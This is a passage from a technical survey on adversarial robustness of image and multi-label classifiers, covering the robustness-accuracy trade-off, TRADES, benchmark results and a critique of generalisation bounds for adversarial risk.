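With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a clean error of 1% caps robust accuracy at 19%. To reach the cap, a classifier has to make all its errors on the 5% of clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and get a fifth of those wrong ($a = 0$, $b = 0.2$). It then classifies $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$ of attacked inputs correctly. At 96% clean accuracy the cap is 76%, and at 99.9% it is 1.9%. A classifier that ignores the weak features is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs.

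Adversarial training finds this last classifier, at least among linear ones. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ to the average margin but lets the attacker take away at least $2\eta$, so the training loss is lowest when the weight is zero. Ordinary training on the same data gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Extra data can't help, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution. (In multi-label data, correlated labels can produce a trade-off too.)

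*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. If the label is $+1$ and the strong feature is already $-1$, every feature points to $-1$ after the attack. With the numbers above, the objection applies to almost all attacked inputs, because the reversed weak features typically favour the wrong label by odds of about 65 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right one by only 19 to one. Under this distribution, the attack has turned the input into a member of the other class, so it is sensible for a classifier to change its answer.

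How much this objection weakens the theorem depends on who decides what the label is. Someone who can't perceive the weak features would judge by the strong one and say that nothing had changed. Tsipras and colleagues think something similar could happen with photographs. They point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. Adversarial training would then stop the networks from using real information about the benchmark's labels, even if people never use it.

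### TRADES and the price of robustness

A developer who can't have both kinds of accuracy may still want to choose between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier gets the clean input right but some allowed perturbation changes its answer. Leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, so every clean error is also a robust error, and robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a robust error of 96.5% splits into 4.8% clean error and 91.7% boundary error. For their PGD-trained network, 54.2% splits into 12.7% and 41.5%. PGD training therefore cut boundary error by about 50 points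 and raised clean error by about eight. In a multi-label classifier, the same split applies to each label separately.

Both terms in the identity could be zero, so it doesn't imply a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they can't both be zero. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the two classes alternate in strips of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no clean errors, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a strip of the other class, so the attacker can change all of its predictions. A classifier that always answers $+1$ is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

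Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(h_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x), h_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs and does not use the true label. PGD searches for the perturbation that maximizes the difference between the two outputs. It has to start from $x$ plus slight random noise, because at $x$ the outputs are equal and the gradient is zero. A larger weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$) pushes the decision boundary further from the training inputs.

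On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and an 18-layer network, they measured the effect of the weight:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about four, but raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six points and lowers clean accuracy by about five. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights.

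With a larger CIFAR-10 network and $\beta = 1$, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues under a similar attack. TRADES did better on both, so the older network had lost more clean accuracy than its robustness required. Much of the measured loss could therefore come from the training method.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

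In the examples of Tsipras and Zhang, an attacker can move an input from one class to where inputs of another class lie. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes are that close. (This is not the Yang group that studies attackability.) For each image, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet, one of their four datasets, groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

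| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. If two images are more than twice the budget apart, no image is within the budget of both. All the distances in the table are more than twice the budget, and on CIFAR-10 the budget could be more than three times larger before any overlap.

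They use this separation to prove that a perfect classifier exists. Suppose inputs of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and let the classifier pick the class that contains the nearest possible input. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation of size at most $r$ changes each of these distances by at most $r$, so the input stays at least as close to its own class as to any other. Clean and robust accuracy are then both 100%. They conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the two-feature distribution isn't separated, because its bell curves overlap and its strong feature is sometimes wrong. They add that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem applies only when the perturbation budget is much larger, relative to the distance between classes, than in image experiments.

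However, the proof requires all possible images of each class, and a training set contains only some of them. The distances are also unsurprising, because two unrelated photographs, even two of dogs, nearly always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values. A new dog picture may be no closer to the training images of dogs than to those of cats, in which case the separation doesn't help a classifier recognise it.

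*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when no algorithm can reliably learn it. The paper constructs a family of distributions in which the sign of one fragile feature always gives the label. The other features are robust and also determine the label, but by a rule that differs between distributions. Every distribution in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can easily find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet no learning algorithm achieves even 51% robust accuracy on average over the family. So a perfect classifier for CIFAR-10 could exist without any method being able to find it from the available images.

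Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also looked at trained networks. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of the clean training images but only 83.5% of the clean test images. Under attack, it correctly classified about 93% of the training images and 43.5% of the test images. The network was thus both accurate and robust on nearly all the training images, as one would expect if the trade-off came from poor generalisation. This doesn't rule out the two-feature explanation, however, because a large network can memorise the training examples whose strong feature is wrong.

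Dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On SVHN, adding it to one robust method raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. The ordinary network with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%, only 1.5 points higher. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES at $\beta = 6$ raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% but left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.7%, nine points below the ordinary network.

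### How correct extra data can hurt

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also think that the cost would disappear with enough data, and explain why it appears when data is limited. They show that adding perturbed examples with correct labels can make a model worse, even in linear regression without any noise.

The target is $x \cdot \theta^*$ for some unknown vector $\theta^*$, and the learner picks the shortest vector that fits all the training points. Let $\theta^* = (1, 0, 1)$, and suppose the only training point is $(0, 0, 1)$. The learner's estimate is then $(0, 0, 1)$, which is wrong only in the first coordinate. Adding the point $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct target, 1, forces the first two coordinates to add up to 1. The shortest vector splits this evenly, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The first coordinate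 is now closer to the truth, but the second has become wrong.

Test error depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and have variances 1 and 10, the extra point raises the mean squared error from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. The point's label was correct, but more than one vector still fit the data, and the preference for short vectors selected one with a higher test error. With equal variances the extra point would have reduced the error, and with enough points in different directions only one vector would fit.

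On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training first helped clean accuracy and then hurt it as the data grew. These seemingly opposite trends may be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. For a strong attacker, whose perturbations are large enough to change the true target, the gap remains even with infinite data.

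They study robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary classifier first labels a large collection of unlabelled images. A second network then trains on all the images, with one loss for the clean versions and one for the perturbed versions. They prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting estimator has no higher clean error than the ordinary one, and its robust error equals its clean error. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled images.

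| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved both clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods. They also helped ordinary training, so the fair baseline is the 96.4% clean accuracy it reached with those images. PGD training with the unlabelled images was 4.6 points below that baseline, compared with a gap of 7.9 points when neither method used them. The smaller gap supports the finite-data explanation, but it doesn't show that more data would close the gap completely.

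The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Rotated images still clearly show the same object, and networks benefit from training on them.

### Generated images and scale

Generated images offer a way to test whether too little data is the cause. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks on up to 300 million images from generative models, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Their best network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, the latter up from a previous best of about 71%.

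They also fitted a formula for the loss of a network with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{s}} + \frac{B}{D^{t}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Better generated images lower both $B$ and $E$. The fit showed that earlier work had used networks too large for their datasets. A network with less than a third of the previous record holder's parameters, using the same computation, reached about one point higher robust accuracy. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

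To find out what makes up the last 10%, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. They judged that 727 of these images no longer showed their original class. Some had become unrecognisable, and others clearly looked like something else, such as a horse that people took for a different animal. If the three people had classified every other attacked image correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the images that remained valid, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%.

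Three people from the same team are a small sample, but the result counts against the view that robustness and accuracy are fully compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues had argued that perturbations are imperceptible by definition, so human vision proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues had found that the distance between CIFAR-10 classes was nearly seven times the perturbation budget. Yet for about 7% of the test images, the standard budget was enough to change what people saw. We can infer little from the distances between existing photographs about the images an attacker can create in between. When a perturbation changes what people see, the classifier faces the trade-off of the two-feature model, because keeping the original label means ignoring what the picture now shows.

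The clean accuracy of 93.68% is still below the 95.2% that an ordinary network reached in 2017 on the 50,000 real images alone. The finite-data explanation may nonetheless be right, because generated images are imperfect and Bartoldson and colleagues trained with TRADES at $\beta = 5$, which gives up some clean accuracy for robustness. Overall, the evidence suggests that most of the clean accuracy lost in early experiments was avoidable. Some of the remaining loss occurs because the perturbation budget is too large for certain images, and nobody has shown how much would remain without those images.

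### Current benchmark figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, still ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026. A variant called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features after training, scores higher against AutoAttack, at 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so the variant ranked second. On CIFAR-100, the leading network had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

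For ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a highest robust accuracy of 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. This network also uses MeanSparse, and the robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack, so an adapted attack might lower it too.

Bunzel is mainly interested in how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. Papers on robustness usually report the robust network's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. He compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones, matching the network design where he could.

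| Benchmark and budget | Average clean accuracy, robust networks | Average cost against a matching ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

About half of the matches are only approximate, because nobody has published an ordinary result for the same design. With exact matches alone, the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points and the other figures hardly change. The averages also include networks from as early as 2018. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% clean accuracy, 13 points below the best ordinary network of any design. In the matched comparisons, the best robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by the same margin on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean budget.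 However, the ImageNet baselines use older training recipes, so the lead on ImageNet may disappear against a well-trained ordinary network.

Better training can still improve clean and robust accuracy at once. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured RobustBench networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Of two networks with the same 88-million-parameter Swin-B design, the one from 2022 had 75.3% clean and 38.8% robust accuracy, and the one from 2024 had 79.1% and 53.1%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports a training method that raises both accuracies compared with PGD training. Gains over an earlier robust method show that the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk, but a comparison with ordinary training is needed to show whether any loss remains.

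### Uneven cost across classes

Average accuracy can hide classes on which the network does very badly. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, found that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an average robust accuracy of 51%, but 74% for its best class and only 23.5% for its worst. Its clean accuracy averaged 82.4% but was 63.3% for the worst class. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy averaged 28% and was 0% for the worst class. Accuracy also varies between classes after ordinary training, but the differences are smaller. Every CIFAR-10 class has the same number of training images, so the differences there can't be due to some classes being rarer than others.

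Pethick and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises street signs with 99% average accuracy but never recognises a stop sign. Their remedy changes how often each class comes up in training. For each training example, the algorithm draws a class and then an image from that class. Classes with high losses under attack get exponentially more weight. Half of the draws are uniform across classes, so each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes still makes up at least 5% of the training examples.

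| CIFAR-10 accuracy | PGD training | With class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, average | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Clean, worst class | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Robust, average | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Robust, worst class | 23.5% | 32.0% |

The worst class gained 8.5 points of robust accuracy and 5 points of clean accuracy, while average robust accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The extra computation was negligible.

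## A bound on the adversarial risk of a multi-label classifier

The CIFAR-10 experiments concern classifiers that pick one class. For multi-label classifiers, the theoretical argument for adversarial training comes from Yang and colleagues, who derived an upper bound on adversarial risk. The bound is the worst-case empirical loss plus several terms that depend on the classifier's weights, the number of labels and the amount of data. They therefore recommend adversarial training, which lowers the worst-case empirical loss, and low-rank weight matrices, which lower one of the other terms.

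### The bound for linear classifiers

Theorem 1 covers linear classifiers. The input $x$ is a row of $d$ numbers, and the classifier multiplies it by a $d \times m$ weight matrix $W$ to get one score per label. The loss is the Euclidean distance between the scores and the true labels:

$$L(h(x), y) = \|y - xW\|_2.$$

If a predicted label is wrong, its score is on the wrong side of zero, so it is at least 1 away from the true value of $+1$ or $-1$. With $k$ wrong labels, the loss is at least $\sqrt{k}$.

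According to the theorem, the following holds with probability at least $1-\tau$ over the choice of training examples:

$$R_\varepsilon(h) \le \hat{R}_\varepsilon(h) + 96\sqrt{\frac{B\Lambda r(1+B\Lambda)}{n}} + \frac{12\sqrt{\pi}\,C\,(m+2B)}{\sqrt{n}} + (m+\Lambda B)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

As before, $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ the number of labels. The other symbols are:

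- $B$, the largest Euclidean length of an input.
- $\Lambda$, an upper limit on the spectral norm $\|W\|$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch an input.
- $r$, the rank of $W$, or the number of independent directions in the input that affect the scores. If 16 labels have a weight matrix of rank 4, all 16 scores are combinations of the same four numbers.
- $C$, the larger of $\|W\|$ and 1.

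Only the first term on the right depends on how the classifier performs under attack. The other three, which I'll call the rank term, the distance term and the confidence term, limit how far the risk on new data can exceed it. All three shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving them takes four times as many examples.

### How the proof works

Yang and colleagues build on *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018), which covers classifiers that give each input a single label. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test inputs come from the same fixed distribution. This assumption fails under attack because the perturbed inputs depend on the classifier.

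Tu and colleagues get around this by giving the attacker more power. Their attacker may replace the distribution of clean examples with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must be moved to turn one into the other. If an attacker moves every input by at most $\varepsilon$, the average move is also at most $\varepsilon$, so the stronger attacker can do everything the original one can.

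The stronger attacker is also easier to analyse. Write $z = (x, y)$ for an example, $f(z)$ for its loss and $d(z, z') = \|x - x'\|_2 + \|y - y'\|_2$ for the distance between two examples. A duality theorem turns the limit on the average distance into a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and the worst-case risk becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sup_{z'} \big( f(z') - \lambda\, d(z, z') \big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

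The average is now over the original distribution, and the attacker chooses the best replacement for each example separately. Standard tools can therefore bound the gap between the average on training data and the average on test data. This gap depends on how much the function inside the expectation can vary as the Lagrange multiplier and the classifier change.

Take the price first. The loss is Lipschitz, which means that it changes at a limited rate. By the triangle inequality,

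$$|f(z') - f(z)| \le \|(x'-x)W\|_2 + \|y'-y\|_2 \le C\, d(z, z').$$

Once the penalty per unit of distance reaches $C$, the total penalty for moving an example is at least as large as the gain, so only values between 0 and $C$ matter. Multiplying the width of this range by $m + 2B$, an upper bound on the distance between any two examples, gives the distance term.

For the variation between classifiers, the proof uses a covering number. This is the smallest number of classifiers such that every classifier in the family has nearly the same loss as one of them on every input. The losses of two classifiers with weights $W$ and $W'$ differ by at most $B\|W - W'\|$, so it is enough to cover the matrices. Yang and colleagues put the covering number at

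$$\Big(1 + \frac{4B\Lambda}{u}\Big)^r,$$

where $u/2$ is the allowed difference in loss. Its logarithm is proportional to $r$. The bound uses the square root of that logarithm, so the rank term grows with $\sqrt{r}$.

This last step looks wrong. The lemma behind it counts the points needed to cover the outputs of one matrix of rank $r$ when the input ranges over a ball. The proof has to cover all matrices of rank $r$, and it takes $r(d+m-r)$ numbers to specify each one. With 1,000 features, 16 labels and full rank, the exponent should therefore be 16,000, but the proof uses 16. The larger exponent would make the rank term about 32 times larger. Tu and colleagues' bound for a linear classifier with one label, whose rank is 1, also suggests an error, because it contains a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ that Theorem 1 lacks. They suspect, though, that a different method of proof could remove that factor.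 Lower rank would still reduce the bound with the corrected exponent, because $r(d+m-r)$ also falls as the rank falls.

### Two different attackers

Yang and colleagues' definition of adversarial risk combines features of the two attackers. It takes a maximum for each example separately, as adversarial training does, but limits the attacker by the Wasserstein distance between distributions.

A limit on the average distance allows attacks that the same limit on each input rules out. Suppose ten training inputs each lie 0.5 away from the decision threshold. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.1 cannot flip any predictions. If only the average distance has to stay within 0.1, the attacker can move two inputs by 0.5 each, leave the other eight alone, and flip two predictions.

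The proof compares training and test data under the second attacker, so the first term of the bound should also be the training loss under that attacker. Adversarial training minimizes the loss under the first attacker, which can be lower. The theorem therefore supports adversarial training less directly than it seems to, even if PGD found the exact maximum for every example.

### From clean loss to worst-case loss

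The second part of Theorem 1 limits the worst-case empirical loss itself:

$$\hat{R}_\varepsilon(h) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y_i - x_iW\|_2 + C\varepsilon.$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $\delta W$, whose length is at most $\|W\|\varepsilon$, so by the triangle inequality the loss rises by at most $\|W\|\varepsilon$. If the attacker can change only the inputs, $\|W\|$ can replace $C$ in the bound. Setting the dual variable to $C$ in the dual formula shows that the inequality also holds for the stronger attacker.

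In the earlier example with two labels, the weights $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ stretch every perturbation by exactly 5. Both scores are 1.2 and both true labels are $+1$, so the clean loss is 0.28. With a budget of 0.3, the inequality bounds the loss by $0.28 + 1.5 = 1.78$. The perturbation $(0.297, 0.042)$ reaches this bound, but it raises both scores to about 2.26 and so makes both correct predictions more confident. The perturbation that flips the first predicted label gives a smaller loss of 1.32.

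This happens because the Euclidean loss penalises a score for overshooting $+1$ as much as for falling short of it. A search for the highest loss can then end at a harmless input. The logistic loss avoids this problem because it always falls as the margin grows. The theorem also doesn't apply to attackability, because the number of wrong labels jumps at the threshold, so no constant $C$ bounds its rate of change.

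Together, the two inequalities bound the adversarial risk by the sum of the clean loss, the budget times $C$, and the three remaining terms. One could try to lower this sum without any attack during training, by fitting clean data and penalising large weights. Tu and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which adds to the clean training loss a penalty equal to the budget times an estimate of how fast the loss can rise.

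### The bound in numbers

Yang and colleagues' stalkerware data has 966 apps and 16 labels, and they train on half of the apps, or 483 examples. The table gives the bound for this size, with inputs of length at most 1 and a failure probability of 5%. Its last column is the highest loss their proof allows, $m + \Lambda B$.

| Rank | Spectral norm | Rank term | Distance term | Confidence term | Ceiling on the loss |
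|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 24.7 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.2 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 17 |
| 16 | 4 | 78.1 | 69.7 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 19.5 | 69.7 | 1.1 | 20 |

In the first row, the rank term alone is higher than the maximum possible loss, so the bound is vacuous and would hold for any classifier with these norms, however badly it performed. Lowering the rank doesn't fix this, because the distance term also exceeds the maximum loss. Smaller weights don't help with that term either, since $C$ can't drop below 1.

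The ceiling of 17 is loose because the proof uses 16 as the Euclidean length of a list of 16 values of $+1$ or $-1$, when the actual length is 4. With a spectral norm of 1 and inputs of length at most 1, the clean loss always lies between 3 and 5. A useless classifier that gives every label a score of zero has a loss of exactly 4 on every input, attacked or not.

To match the labels exactly, the score vector must have length 4, which requires a spectral norm of at least 4. The fourth row is therefore more realistic for an accurate classifier, and its three terms add up to about 149. With fewer than roughly 670,000 training examples, that sum stays above 4, and the theorem cannot show that a full-rank classifier, even one with zero worst-case empirical loss, does better than the useless one.

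These figures are rough because the proof absorbs some unspecified constants into $\Lambda$. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give loose bounds, partly because it always assumes the worst distribution within the allowed distance. A loose upper bound can still identify quantities worth reducing, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk. Yang and colleagues call the worst-case empirical loss a sensitive indicator of the adversarial risk, but the theorem doesn't show this. When the bound is this loose, the risk can rise while the worst-case empirical loss falls, as it does in robust overfitting.

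### What adversarial training and low rank change

Adversarial training targets the first term of the bound. It affects the other terms only if it happens to change the norm or rank of the weights. Lowering the rank of the weights reduces the rank term, which halves when the rank drops from 16 to 4.

Low rank alone can make matters worse, though. Suppose each of the 16 labels has a weight vector of length 1. If the vectors are all perpendicular, the rank is 16 and the spectral norm is 1 (first row of the table). If they are all identical, the rank is 1 but the spectral norm is 4 (last row), because a perturbation in the shared direction moves all 16 scores at once. The rank term falls from 24.7 to 19.5, but the distance term quadruples, and so does the amount $C\varepsilon$ that an attack can add to the loss.

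So the norm has to stay small as well. Yang and colleagues' nuclear-norm penalty encourages both low rank and a small norm, since it penalises the sum of the singular values and the spectral norm is the largest of them. It may also raise the clean loss, because a classifier with few directions and small weights can't fit every combination of labels.

### Neural networks

Theorem 2 extends the bound to networks with $q$ layers. Layer $i$ has a weight matrix $A_i$ of rank $r_i$, and its activation function has a slope of at most $\rho_i$. The constant $C$ becomes

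$$C_{nn} = \max\Big\{1,\ \prod_{i=1}^{q} \rho_i \|A_i\|\Big\},$$

which limits how much the whole network can amplify a perturbation. The rank term becomes

$$\frac{96\sqrt{q\,m\,\Lambda_q}\,\sum_{i=1}^{q} r_i\sqrt{d_i \Lambda_i C_i}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $d_i$ is the width of layer $i$, $\Lambda_i$ limits its spectral norm, and $C_i$ is a product of slopes and norms over part of the network. (In the conference version, Yang and colleagues print the input dimension in place of the number of layers, apparently by mistake.) The ranks now enter as a weighted sum over the layers, without the square root. Reducing the rank of a single layer lowers only that layer's share.

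The product of norms grows quickly with depth. If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2 and slopes of at most 1, the product is 1,024, so the bound allows a perturbation of length 0.01 to add 10.2 to the loss. Yet if the network's outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the loss for 16 labels cannot exceed 8. The proof also assumes bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, so it does not cover ReLU networks such as Inception-V3, which Yang and colleagues use for their image experiments.

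### Whether attacks make generalisation harder

The last three terms of Theorem 1 don't include the budget $\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound for clean data, which has the same three terms. By their account, then, an attacker raises the loss on the training data but doesn't increase the amount the bound adds for new data.

The clean bound is looser than it needs to be. In Tu and colleagues' version, the distance term disappears when the budget is zero, because there is no penalty to choose. Yang and colleagues replace the range of penalties with the constant $C$, so the term remains even at zero budget. Without it, the clean bound for the first row of the table would be 17.4 lower, and that difference would be attributed to the attacker.

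Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, measured the extra difficulty more directly. Give every training example a random sign $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and see how well the best function in a family $\mathcal{F}$ can match the signs:

$$\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

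The Rademacher complexity of a family of functions measures how well its members can match random signs. A family that matches them well can also fit the noise in its training data, so a high value allows a large gap between training and test loss. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity with each function value $f(z_i)$ replaced by its worst value within the perturbation budget.

Consider a linear classifier with one label and a weight vector $w$ of Euclidean length at most $\Lambda$. As in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, an attack on every feature lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can be as large as $\Lambda\sqrt{d}$. The random signs typically add up to about $\sqrt{n}$, so after division by $n$ the attack contributes about $\varepsilon\Lambda\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{n}$. Yin and colleagues prove that, for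 some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}},\ c\,\varepsilon\Lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{n}}\Big\} \le \mathfrak{R}_{\text{adv}} \le \mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\Lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{n}}.$$

The adversarial complexity is therefore never below the clean one, and the dependence on $d$ remains unless one limits the sum of the absolute weights directly. A similar lower bound, with the same factor of $\sqrt{d}$, holds for neural networks with limited spectral norms. In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, the gap between training and test performance under attack grew with the number of features, and penalising the absolute weights could reduce it.

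For photographs the extra term may be small. The clean complexity is about $\Lambda/\sqrt{n}$ times the typical length of an input, which also grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, while $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ is 1.7 at the usual budget of 8/255. For linear classifiers the attack would then add only about 6% to the clean complexity, far too little to explain the gap between training and test images under attack.

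The penalty for high dimension also depends on the norm. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the analysis to budgets in other norms. With a Euclidean budget, an attacker lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon\Lambda$, and the extra complexity is at most $\varepsilon\Lambda/(2\sqrt{n})$, whatever the dimension. Yang and colleagues use Euclidean budgets, so omitting $\varepsilon$ from the last three terms makes little difference in the linear case. With inputs of length 1 and a budget of 0.1, the attack would add about 5% to the complexity.

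Deep networks are harder to analyse because nobody has a formula for the worst perturbation. The usual proofs go through a network layer by layer and treat the inputs as fixed, but the worst-case input changes whenever any layer changes. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced intermediate adversarial examples, which let them compare two networks without knowing the worst input for either. For a network with $q$ layers of width at most $w$, whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms of at most $M_1, \dots, M_q$ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), the complexity is at most of order

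$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,w\,\sqrt{q \log q}\,\prod_{i=1}^{q} M_i}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The bound adds the budget to the size of the inputs. With pixel values of up to 1, a budget of 8/255 raises the bound by about 3%. But on CIFAR-10, robust networks have roughly 80% robust accuracy on training images and 60% on test images, a gap of about 20 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the weights explain the gap, because networks with larger weight norms tended to have larger gaps in their experiments. Their result covers binary and multi-class classifiers but not multi-label ones.

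### Newer bounds for many labels

Recent theory on multi-label classifiers mostly doesn't cover attacks, except for a later information-theoretic bound for correlated labels. In *Generalization Analysis for Multi-Label Learning*, Zhang and Zhang (2024) study how the gap between training and test loss depends on the number of labels, $m$. Standard arguments give bounds on this gap that grow in proportion to $m$ or $\sqrt{m}$. Zhang and Zhang prove bounds that don't grow with $m$, apart from logarithmic factors, for losses such as the average or the maximum over the labels. The distance term in Theorem 1 grows almost in proportion to $m$, partly because the theorem's loss is a sum over the labels.

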